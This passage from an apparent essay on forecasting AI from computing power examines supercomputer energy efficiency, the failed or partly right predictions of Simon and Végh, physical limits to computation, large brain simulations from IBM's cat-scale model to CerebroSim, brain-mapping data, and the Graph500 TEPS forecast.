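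The table gives the energy each machine uses per operation on Linpack, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The figures for the exaflop machines come from the November 2026 list.

| Machine | Year | Measured speed | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 2011 | 10.5 petaflop/s | 12 to 13 MW | about 1,200 pJ |
| Titan | 2012 | 17.59 petaflop/s | 8.21 MW | 467 pJ |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.353 exaflop/s | 24.61 MW | 18 pJ |
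| Aurora | 2023 | 1.012 exaflop/s | 38.70 MW | 38 pJ |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.809 exaflop/s | 29.69 MW | 16 pJ |
| JUPITER | 2025 | 1.0 exaflop/s | 15.79 MW | 16 pJ |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2.198 exaflop/s | 42.22 MW | 19 pJ |

Frontier uses about 26 times less energy per operation than Titan. Titan already had accelerators, so a one-time switch to accelerators can't explain the improvement. The accelerators themselves improved because their transistors shrank and AMD, which made Frontier's chips, added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. AMD also placed the memory right beside the processor, which saves energy on moving data.

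LineShine is further evidence against Simon's view because it uses about 60 times less energy per operation than the K computer, although neither machine has accelerators. Each core in LineShine's processors has instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers, and fast memory attached to the chip acts as a large cache (Lockwood, 2026, *ISC'26 recap*). Accelerators also have these features, so ordinary processors have partly caught up by copying them. Simon had also been willing to bet that accelerators would power all of the ten fastest machines by 2015, but in 2026 they power eight.

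His worry about the benchmark also proved wrong. JUPITER's run in 2025 took about a hundred minutes (Lockwood, 2025, *ISC'25 recap*). Simon's own point about memory partly explains why. With *n* equations, Linpack stores about *n*² numbers and performs about (2/3)*n*³ operations, so the work grows as memory to the power of 1.5. If a machine is 1,000 times as fast but has less than 100 times the memory, a problem that fills its memory takes less time than before.

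Simon was right about clock speeds. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, slower than many desktop chips of 2004. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives it 13.79 million cores. By Lockwood's reckoning, each core can perform 128 operations per clock step, which accounts for the machine's peak performance:

13.79 × 10^6 cores × 128 operations × 1.55 × 10^9 steps per second = 2.74 exaflop/s

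He was also right about moving data, but data movement barely affects Linpack, which performs many operations on each number it fetches from memory. On HPCG, a benchmark that needs much more data for each operation, LineShine leads the world with 22 petaflop/s, according to TOP500. That is 1 percent of its Linpack speed. A forecaster who assumes that an exaflop machine will run every task, including brain simulation, at its Linpack speed can therefore overestimate its useful speed a hundredfold.

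Money also affected the date, though it is harder to say by how much. The Next Platform calls the exaflop barrier as much economic as technical, and puts JUPITER's six-year budget at €500 million, close to the price of Frontier. Simon's forecast was correct even though he badly underestimated how much efficiency would improve. Winning the bet doesn't confirm all his reasons for expecting a delay, because he gave enough of them that some could be wrong without changing the result.

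### Végh's ceiling

Simon thought an exaflop machine would arrive late. Végh (2019) predicted in *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* that it would never arrive without a breakthrough, because measured performance would level off at around 0.35 exaflop/s. He was responding partly to researchers who had noticed the 2013 slowdown but still extrapolated to a zettaflop machine (10^21 FLOP/s) in little more than a decade.

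Végh based his argument on Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, which limits how much time processors can save by sharing a job. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and one of those hours consists of steps that only one processor can do. With 99 processors, the job takes one hour for those steps and one hour for everything else, so it runs 50 times faster. With 990 processors it takes 1.1 hours and runs 91 times faster. However many processors join in, the job still takes more than an hour, so the speed-up can never reach 100. If *s* is the fraction of the work that processors can't share and *k* is the number of processors, the general formula is:

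speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

In a supercomputer with millions of cores, even a tiny unshared fraction limits the speed-up. In *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on*, Végh (2018) included in this fraction anything that keeps processors waiting. A signal takes about a microsecond to cross a large machine and return, or roughly 1,000 steps of a one-gigahertz clock. Switching between a program and the operating system takes about 20,000 steps. One processor may also have to start the others one after another. Végh concluded that the speed-up would level off near 10 million, which corresponds to an unshared fraction of 10^-7.

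He checked this against the TOP500. Dividing the speed-up by the number of processors gives the share of peak performance that a machine should achieve:

measured / peak = 1 / (k × s + 1 − s)

The list gives measured performance, peak performance and the number of cores, so Végh could solve for *s*. For Summit he got 1.7 × 10^-7. He then took the ten fastest machines of November 2018 and calculated how fast they would run if their owners kept adding processors while *s* stayed the same. Their predicted speeds levelled off at around 0.35 exaflop/s. He called even this optimistic, because a larger machine would take longer to organise.

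Fugaku passed the ceiling almost immediately. It took first place in June 2020, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022?* (2021) gives its speed as 0.442 exaflop/s. Végh was not persuaded. In a follow-up paper, *Finally, how many efficiencies the supercomputers have?* (2020), which he updated after the 2021 lists, he wrote that Fugaku had "stalled at about 40% of its planned capacity" and that Frontier, which went on to pass an exaflop/s in 2022, had shown "no sign of life".

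Amdahl's law is correct, but Végh was wrong to assume that the unshared fraction would stay near its 2018 value. One reason is that operators run larger problems on larger machines. In the example above, suppose the work that processors can share grows from 99 hours to 9,900 while the unshared part still takes one hour. With 9,900 processors the job takes two hours, nearly 5,000 times faster than with one. The 100-fold limit applied only to the smaller job. Linpack benefits from larger problems because its arithmetic grows faster than the data it has to move. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this argument in the 1980s, and Végh knew of it but thought Gustafson had misread Amdahl's terms.

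Engineers also reduced the waiting by grouping processors so that no single one had to direct all the others, a method whose benefits Végh recognised. By his formula, LineShine's unshared fraction is 1.8 × 10^-8, about a tenth of Summit's. That is below the 5 × 10^-8 he had calculated as the absolute limit for a machine that uses its operating system in the usual way.

Faster processors also raise the ceiling, because the highest possible speed is the speed of one processor divided by *s*. The calculation that gave 0.35 exaflop/s for the machines of 2018 gives about 11 exaflop/s for LineShine, whose cores each have a peak of about 198 gigaflop/s. Because the ceiling rose about thirtyfold in eight years, it is little help in predicting where growth will stop.

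Some of Végh's analysis has held up better. He found that copying data between ordinary processors and accelerators wasted a lot of time. LineShine avoids this copying and comes closer to its peak performance than El Capitan does. He also gave a higher limit, which nobody has tested, of 10 exaflop/s for a future machine with a billion processors.

Meuer and Végh made opposite predictions, but both misjudged whether a trend would continue. Meuer assumed that speed would keep growing at its old rate. Végh assumed that the unshared fraction would stop falling, although it had fallen for 25 years in his own data.

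### The physical limits that remain

Energy is a more serious constraint. The most efficient machine on the list uses 13.6 picojoules per operation. Landauer's principle, which also gave the rough ceiling on the brain threshold, puts the minimum energy for erasing one bit at:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. The best machine uses nearly five billion times the minimum energy per operation at room temperature.

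Designers can't close most of that gap, because one operation involves many bits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so multiplying two such numbers takes about 2,800 one-digit products, plus the additions to combine them. If an operation involves 10,000 switching events, and each erases a bit, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 500,000.

The need for reliability further reduces the possible gain in efficiency. The probability that random thermal motion disturbs a switch using energy *E* is roughly e^(−E/kT). A machine as fast as LineShine would have about 2 × 10^27 switching events a day. Keeping the expected number of errors below one a day requires about 63 times *kT* of energy per event, which comes to 0.0026 picojoules per operation. On these rough assumptions, chips could become about 5,000 times as efficient as today's best.

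Real chips will probably get much less than that, because they also have to charge the wires that carry data. In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. They allowed for wires and leakage, but counted 4-bit operations instead of 64-bit ones. Circuits that correct errors, or that avoid erasing information, could in principle do better, but nobody has built a supercomputer from them.

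The brain's efficiency suggests that some kinds of computation could use much less energy. Simon said in 2013 that the brain, which runs on 20 to 40 watts, would still be a million times more efficient than an exaflop machine. His comparison assumes that the brain does as much computation as an exaflop machine. If it instead does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, and runs on 20 watts, it uses 0.02 picojoules per operation, about 700 times less than the most efficient listed supercomputer.

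At a conference in Hamburg in 2025, Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, extended current trends to a zettaflop machine in 2035 that would need one gigawatt, which he called an "energy wall". Such a machine would use one picojoule per operation, about a fourteenth of what the most efficient machine uses now. Reaching that level will take about ten years if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, as it did from Titan to Eni's HPC7, and more than 50 years at the pace since 2023. The top machine's speed would also have to nearly double every year until 2035, but recently it has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year.

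Lockwood thinks a gigawatt is no more a barrier than 20 megawatts was for an exaflop machine. If a single gigawatt machine is too hard to build, he thinks engineers could connect four 250-megawatt machines with a very fast network, as AI companies have begun to do for training. No single site would then have to supply a gigawatt, but the machines would need at least as much electricity in total.

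Satoshi Matsuoka, who presented plans for Fugaku's successor at the same conference, proposed to reach zettaflop performance on 40 megawatts before 2030. He expected better hardware to make the machine 10 to 20 times as fast as Fugaku, and shorter numbers to add a factor of 2 to 8. Replacing parts of a simulation with neural networks that approximate the result would add a further factor of 10 to 25. Together these would make the machine 200 to 4,000 times as fast as Fugaku, equivalent to between 88 exaflop/s and 1.7 zettaflop/s. The hardware improvement alone would give only 4 to 9 exaflop/s, so whether his forecast succeeds will depend mostly on whether people count the gains from shorter numbers and neural networks.

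## Brain simulations on the largest supercomputers

One way to get the software for a thinking machine is to copy a brain, as Cannon suggested in reply to Allen. Researchers have to decide which parts of the brain to reproduce. They can then calculate a brain threshold by multiplying the number of those parts by the operations needed to update each one, much as Kurzweil did with his count of signals.

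In 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made these counts and compared them with the TOP500 trend. An emulation, in their sense, reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The supercomputer runs described below are simulations in a looser sense, and none comes close to being an emulation.

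### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how much detail an emulation would need, so they listed 11 levels, from large modules of the brain down to quantum effects. At level 5, for example, the computer divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, short pieces of the cell with a nearly uniform voltage. For 10^11 neurons the calculation is:

10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations per step × 10^4 steps per second = 10^22 FLOP/s

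To get dates, they started from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that passed a petaflop/s in 2008, and assumed that speed would keep growing tenfold every 3.7 years, or by a factor of 1.86 a year. Their table lists these dates under "$1 million", but Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so the dates apply to a leading supercomputer. The last column below shows when the fastest listed machine passed each speed, or would pass it if the top speed grew from LineShine's by a factor of 1.41 a year.

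| Level | What the computer tracks | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) | Roadmap's year | Passed or now expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 (due) | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their signals | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 (due) | 2022 |
| 5 | Voltages along each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | about 2051 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044 | about 2071 |
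| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048 | about 2078 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2052 | about 2085 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2063 | about 2105 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 | about 2190 |

The hardware for level 4 arrived three years late, with Frontier. Memory has also kept up, and LineShine has enough for level 5. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe it as having 22,680 nodes, each in effect a separate computer with 576 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 13,000 terabytes. But the speed requirement for level 4 may be too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, 1,000 steps a second and 10 operations per connection at each step. That gives 10^19 operations a second, but their table lists 10^18. No listed machine has reached 10^19 on Linpack.

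"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" concluded that full human emulations should be possible before mid-century if simulating the electrophysiology of neurons (its level 5) captures enough detail. At the slower rate of supercomputer growth since 2012, the hardware for level 5 would arrive just after mid-century, and the hardware for any more detailed level would take decades longer.

### IBM's cat-scale model

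*The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known attempt to use a leading machine this way. The simulation ran on Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene/P machine at Lawrence Livermore with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The network had about 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex, and filled almost all of the memory. If the neurons fired once a second on average, one second of activity took 643 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes, to simulate, and this time increased in proportion to the firing rate.

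The project's leader, Dharmendra Modha, expected a human-scale run in nearly real time by 2019. Modha (2009) put the model at 4.5 percent of the human cortex and its speed at 1/83 of real time, on a machine of about half a petaflop/s. Scaling up in proportion gives:

0.5 × 10^15 × 83 / 0.045 = 9.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

He rounded this to a little over one exaflop/s, added 4 petabytes of memory, and read the date off an extended TOP500 chart. However, he used a favourable slowdown of 83. With the paper's slowdown of 643 and an average of one signal a second, the same calculation gives about 7 exaflop/s, which no machine has yet reached on Linpack.

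Horst Simon co-wrote both the paper and the post with the 2019 forecast. A year later he bet against an exaflop machine by that date. The bet didn't quite contradict the post, which said only that such a run "may become possible", but he evidently had little confidence in the chart.

### Markram's objection

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, led the rival Blue Brain project. Days after the announcement, he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the work a scam and a "mass deception of the public" (Futurismic, *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?*, 2009). His scientific objection was that IBM had used point neurons, which have a single voltage for the whole cell and no branches or detailed ion channels, the membrane pores that shape a cell's electrical signals. Markram said this simplification left out 99.999 percent of the brain.

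According to the roadmap, Blue Brain used 8,000 processors to simulate about 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes, or roughly one neuron per processor. IBM put about 11,000 neurons on each processor.

Modha accepted much of this. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he had been telling journalists he had built a cat-scale simulation and not a cat brain. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) reports that even before the announcement he said the model was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". Researchers who build simulators still had reason to be impressed, because it is difficult to spread such a network evenly over 147,456 processors.

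Markram was right that counting neurons doesn't measure how closely a model resembles a cat, but nobody knew whether his own level of detail was the correct one. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that the essential unit might be smaller than the neuron, and that the field lacked a theory to settle the question. Without such a theory, a forecaster can't tell which row of the roadmap's table to use, and the rows for levels 4 and 5 alone differ by a factor of 10,000.

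Markram also made a forecast, promising in a 2009 lecture a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. His date was also 2019, and he missed it by more than Modha did because he had promised far more detail.

### Human-scale runs and their speeds

Very large simulations were already possible in 2005, when, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The cluster couldn't hold that many synapses in memory, so the program generated random ones whenever it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this made the model a poor basis for emulation.

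IBM returned to brain simulation in 2012 with Compass, a simulator for its brain-inspired TrueNorth chip, and wired the network according to a map of long-distance pathways in the macaque brain. Modha (2012) reported a network of 65 billion neurons that fired 8.1 times a second on average. *10^14*, by Wong, Preissl and colleagues, reported a larger run on Sequoia, another Livermore machine, with 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. The following year researchers simulated a smaller network on the K computer, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives its speed. The table also includes a 2006 run, taken from the roadmap, that used six compartments per neuron.

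| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 50 days |
| Six-compartment model, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Blue Gene | 5,942 seconds |
| IBM cat-scale model, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 643 seconds at 1 hertz |
| IBM Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 262,144 cores | 388 seconds |
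| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 96 Blue Gene/Q racks | 1,542 seconds |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 seconds |

These runs didn't get steadily closer to real time, because researchers used bigger machines to build bigger networks. The K computer is a good test of the thresholds, since it was the machine that passed Kurzweil's 10^16 for functional simulation. It took 41 minutes to simulate one second of a network with about 2 percent of the brain's neurons. The work grows roughly with the number of synapses, so running 10^14 of them in real time would take:

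(10^14 / 1.11 × 10^13) × 2,482 × 10.5 × 10^15 = 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s

That is more than 200 times what Modha had estimated from the cat-scale run four years earlier. The models differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. A slowdown depends on how efficiently a program runs on a particular machine, so multiplying it by the machine's Linpack speed gives a poor estimate of how much computing a brain needs.

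Modha later calculated that running the Sequoia simulation in real time would take 12 gigawatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain. That is the power used by about 1,500 Sequoias, so the figure reflects that machine's efficiency more than the energy needs of brain simulation in general. Later supercomputers use far less energy per operation.

By the 2020s, other teams could run models with as many neurons as the human brain. One group simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, according to Feng and colleagues. Their own simulator, CerebroSim, ran 86 billion point neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes in 2026. It sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1 percent of those nodes' peak performance.

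Researchers using Fugaku prioritized detail over size, simulating a mouse's whole cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes. Each node handled about 62 neurons, compared with 4.7 million on LineShine. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain in that much detail at the same pace would require a machine nearly 10,000 times as fast as Fugaku. That is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's figure for level 5. Running the simulation in real time would require an even faster machine.

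### One step of a simulation

LineShine used so little of its peak because a brain simulation does little arithmetic on each piece of data. Suppose a program advances a network of CerebroSim's size by 0.1 milliseconds, the step IBM used in 2009. It begins by updating the voltage *V* of every neuron. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the type in CerebroSim, a simple version of the rule is:

V_new = V + (Δt / τ) × (V_rest − V + R × I)

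The voltage drifts back towards its resting value *V_rest* at a rate set by the time constant *τ*, while incoming current *I*, flowing through resistance *R*, pushes it up or down. If the voltage crosses a limit, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Each update takes about five operations, so updating 86 billion neurons takes 4.3 × 10^11. At its Linpack speed, LineShine could perform these operations in 0.2 microseconds, 500 times faster than real time. A single hop across its network takes longer than that, at 1.07 microseconds.

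The program then delivers the signals. If neurons fire once a second on average, 8.6 million of them fire during this step, and their signals arrive at 10 billion synapses. Each arrival requires little more than an addition, but the processor first has to fetch the data for the synapse and the receiving neuron. These neurons are scattered across memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory access times improved tenfold only every 19 years, while supercomputer speeds improved tenfold in under four years.

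Many of the receiving neurons are also on other nodes. In CerebroSim, each of nearly 300,000 processes simulates its own set of neurons and sends signals to about 19,000 other processes on average. The messages average 357 bytes, but the network's links approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending the messages separately would use only about 4 percent of a link's capacity. A process also cannot start the next step until it has received every signal due in the current one, so one overloaded process can delay the whole machine.

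Feng and colleagues reduced the waiting by using the time that signals take to travel along nerve fibres in real brains. This delay averages 76 steps in their model, so most messages don't have to arrive immediately. The program bundles them and sends them while the processors are busy with other work. This made the simulation 59 to 262 percent faster than it was with standard communication routines, with no change in the hardware's FLOP/s. But when they spread a half-size brain over 18,432 nodes instead of 9,216, efficiency fell from 93 to 71 percent because the processors no longer had enough computation to fill the time that communication took.

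Memory capacity sets a separate limit. The full network wouldn't fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes, which have about 2.7 petabytes between them. CerebroSim saves memory partly by regenerating synapses from a random number generator instead of storing them, as Izhikevich did in 2005. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22 percent of the original in a test on 144 nodes. But regenerating synapses works only if a formula can produce them and they never change, so a network copied from a real brain, or one that learned, would have to store its synapses.

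### What the networks could and couldn't do

The cat-scale model reproduced some large-scale patterns of brain activity. When the researchers stimulated it, waves of firing spread between groups of neurons much as they do in real cortex, and the network sometimes alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. A film showed the model responding to an image of IBM's logo. Modha warned that it wasn't learning the logo, and that the rat-scale model didn't behave like a rat.

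Seventeen years later the tests were still of this kind. Feng and colleagues compared normal and epileptic versions of their network and found that firing was more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one. Their plots show 5,638 of the network's neurons, about one in 15 million. The comparison suggests that the simulator can be useful for studying disease, but it isn't evidence of perception, memory or reasoning, and the researchers didn't claim any.

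The main thing missing was the wiring between individual neurons. For CerebroSim, brain scans supplied the volume of tissue in each small region and the approximate strength of the connections between regions. A region in the cortex contains about 870,000 neurons, and the scans can't show which of them connect to which, so the program assigns those connections at random according to general rules. If a person's knowledge depends on particular connections, the network contains none of that knowledge.

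Nobody knew the strengths of the synapses either, so Feng and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution. They kept the strengths fixed because they thought biologists knew too little about how synapses change across the whole brain. IBM's model had synapses that could change, but it ran too slowly to simulate much experience. At the K computer's pace, one simulated day would take nearly seven years. A newborn brain lacks most adult knowledge and acquires it over years, so even a network with the right learning rules would need something like those years of experience.

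CerebroSim would still need a body. Its background activity comes from random signals, not from eyes or skin, and the network controls no muscles. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a body would take about a hundred teraflop/s and a convincing environment several hundred, both tiny compared with what simulating the brain itself would take.

### The shortage of brain data

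In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected large-scale emulation to have to wait for raw computing power and for money to build automated scanning facilities. Emulation researchers now emphasize data instead. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the main barrier is the need for "more and higher quality experimental data", not hardware or algorithms.

Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates support this, at least for simple models. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, simulating all 86 billion would take 30 to 340 petaflop/s and at most 2.6 petabytes. Several machines have specifications that exceed both requirements. However, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider memory and the connections between processors bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, and LineShine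 reached 24 petaflop/s in an actual run, slightly below the lower speed.

Researchers have learned more about behaviour from small networks with the fruit fly's measured wiring than from randomly wired networks with several hundred thousand times as many neurons. In 2009, IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody had simulated even a fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Since then, researchers have mapped the wiring of the adult fly's brain, and models based on the map have correctly predicted how its neurons respond during feeding and grooming. A single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system of that size.

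A wiring map alone isn't enough to simulate a brain, though. Biologists published the first map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and nearly 40 years later simulations reproduce only some of its basic behaviours. The electron microscopes used to trace connections show little about the proteins that determine a synapse's strength. They also require dead tissue, so researchers have to record the neurons' activity beforehand and seldom have both kinds of data from the same animal. Recordings alone often fit many models. To tell these apart, researchers have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and watch what changes.

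The table summarises what Zanichelli and colleagues found for both kinds of data.

| Animal | Wiring map | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult brains | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80 percent of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million neurons, 1 percent |
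| Human | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of 104. An image of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes), or 150,000 times LineShine's memory, although compression could reduce the size considerably. The roadmap's figures for running an emulation leave out the hardware needed to handle this data.

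The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, a human brain map would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring the price under $100 billion. This is also an extrapolation, and a bold one, because the cost fell by an average factor of about 1.14 a year between 1986 and 2025 and would have to fall by a factor of 2.5 a year to reach $1 by 2030. Automated tracing has improved quickly enough that the past average may be a poor guide, but no one has yet mapped a whole mammal brain at either price.

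Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping its structure. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue under a microscope, but a living brain can hold only so many probes, and only so much light can reach its interior. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in worms, flies and fish, then applying the result to maps of larger brains. Nobody knows whether rules learned from a fly would hold for a human cortex, and we can't find out by building faster supercomputers.

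## The forecast from communication speed

Brain simulations leave most of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity idle because the processors are waiting for data. In 2015 AI Impacts proposed comparing brains and computers by how fast they move information instead of how fast they calculate. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) measures this speed in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points connected by links called edges, and a computer traverses an edge by following it from one point to the next. Neurons and synapses also form a graph, and a signal traverses an edge whenever it crosses a synapse.

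TEPS is an attractive unit partly because signals are easier to count than operations. A TEPS estimate doesn't require a guess at how many calculations each signal is worth, which Kurzweil put at 1,000 and Sandberg at one. In its longer account, *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts also argues that communication is probably a bottleneck for brains, as it is for large computers. It estimates that at least 10 percent of the brain's energy goes to communication, and reasons that brains wouldn't have evolved to use so much energy on something of little value. Ten percent is weak evidence of a bottleneck, although AI Impacts thought the true share could be much higher.

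### The Graph500 benchmark

Supercomputer owners measure TEPS with Graph500, a benchmark whose first ranking appeared in 2010. The program generates a random list of edges, builds a graph from it and picks 64 starting points. From each one, the computer visits the neighbouring points, then their unvisited neighbours, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of edges in the part of the graph it reached, divided by the time taken. If that part has a billion edges and the search takes a hundredth of a second, the computer scores 10^11 TEPS.

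The search involves almost no arithmetic, but it is difficult because a point's neighbours can be anywhere in memory. Fixstars' *Supercomputer “Fugaku” Achieves World No. 1 in Graph500* explains that a large graph has to be spread over many nodes, so the computer must also send many messages across its network. Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the benchmark's organisers, said that supercomputers had developed a "tremendous imbalance" between calculating and moving data.

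### The brain's score

AI Impacts multiplied the number of synapses by the average number of signals each carries:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Most of the uncertainty comes from the signal rate. Nobody had measured it across synapses, so AI Impacts used the average firing rate of neurons. If the neurons that fire most often have more synapses than the others, the result is too low.

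The best computer at the time was Sequoia, the Livermore machine on which IBM had run its largest brain simulation. It scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the low estimate for the brain and about 1/27 of the high estimate.

The comparison assumes that following an edge in the benchmark is much like delivering a signal in a brain. A neuron has thousands of connections, while a point in the benchmark's graph has about 32, but AI Impacts thought the total number of edges mattered more. Sequoia's graph had about 35 trillion edges, and the brain has five to nine times as many synapses, but Fugaku has since searched a graph with about 140 trillion edges.

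A more serious problem is that fast search programs skip edges. Once the search has reached most points, the program can check each remaining point for a single neighbour that it has already visited, then stop looking. The score still includes the edges that the program never followed, whereas a brain simulator has to deliver every signal. Sequoia's own simulation suggests how much the difference could matter. If its neurons fired 8.1 times a second, as they did in IBM's smaller run, it delivered:

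1.37 × 10^14 synapses × 8.1 signals per second / 1,542 = 7.2 × 10^11 signals per second

That is about 3 percent of the machine's Graph500 score. Skipped edges can't explain the whole gap, because the simulator also had to update the neurons, but the score overstated how fast Sequoia could simulate a brain.

### The $100 forecast

AI Impacts estimated that a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour, which made the brain's performance worth between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. It guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, equivalent to a growth factor of 1.78 a year in TEPS per dollar. The wait until the price fell to $100 an hour was therefore:

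- 4 × log₁₀(4,700 / 100) = 6.7 years for the low estimate
- 4 × log₁₀(170,000 / 100) = 12.9 years for the high estimate

Grace gave the range as seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029, but called the rate of price decline a "fairly wild guess". She said that if hardware with the brain's TEPS were enough for human-level AI, such AI should by then be replacing well-paid people. She estimated that hardware at this price already existed by Moravec's threshold and would exist in about four years by Kurzweil's, so her own forecast was the latest of the three.

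Graph500 records have since risen as follows. Graph500 (2022) announced the second score, Fujitsu the third and NVIDIA the last.

| List | Machine | Trillion TEPS |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 23.8 |
| November 2022 | Fugaku | 103 |
| November 2024 | Fugaku | 204 |
| November 2025 | 8,192 H100 chips in a Dallas data centre | 410 |

The TEPS record grew by a factor of 1.30 a year over 11 years, while the top Linpack speed grew by a factor of 1.44 a year. Some of the growth in TEPS came from software, since Fugaku nearly doubled its score in two years without being replaced. The 2025 record falls inside AI Impacts' range for the brain, which has an upper end of 640 trillion TEPS.

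Prices are further from the forecast. Each H100 in the record run contributed about 50 billion TEPS, so matching the low estimate for the brain would take 360 chips. To keep the total under $100 an hour, each chip, with its share of the servers, network and electricity, would have to cost less than 28 cents an hour, or about $7,300 over the three-year life that AI Impacts assumes. Nvidia's V100, two generations older, cost roughly $10,000 in 2020 without those extras. So the early end of the forecast, 2022, was too soon, and even the hardware of 2025 was too expensive.

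Matching the high estimate for $100 an hour by 2029 would take about 12,800 chips costing less than one cent an hour each. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity alone can cost 7 cents an hour. Reaching the target would therefore require much more efficient chips as well as cheaper ones. AI Impacts' guess that prices would fall tenfold every four years was much too optimistic. At that rate, an H100's performance would have cost about 3 cents an hour by November 2025.

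But the result depends on the size of the graph. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency on small graphs, includes a single computer in Hunan that drew 83 watts and scored 1.8 trillion TEPS. Ten of these computers would match the low estimate for the brain, and a budget of $100 an hour would allow about $260,000 for each, which would make the forecast look correct. However, the computer searched a graph with only about a billion edges, less than 1/100,000 of the number of synapses in the brain. Ten of them would search ten separate graphs, with none of the long-distance communication that the forecast was meant to capture.

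### One machine, several speeds

TEPS and FLOP/s measure different things, but scores can also differ enormously between benchmarks that both count FLOP/s. Linpack spends most of its time multiplying large blocks of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 blocks takes about two billion operations on two million numbers, so the processor performs about 1,000 operations for each number it fetches.

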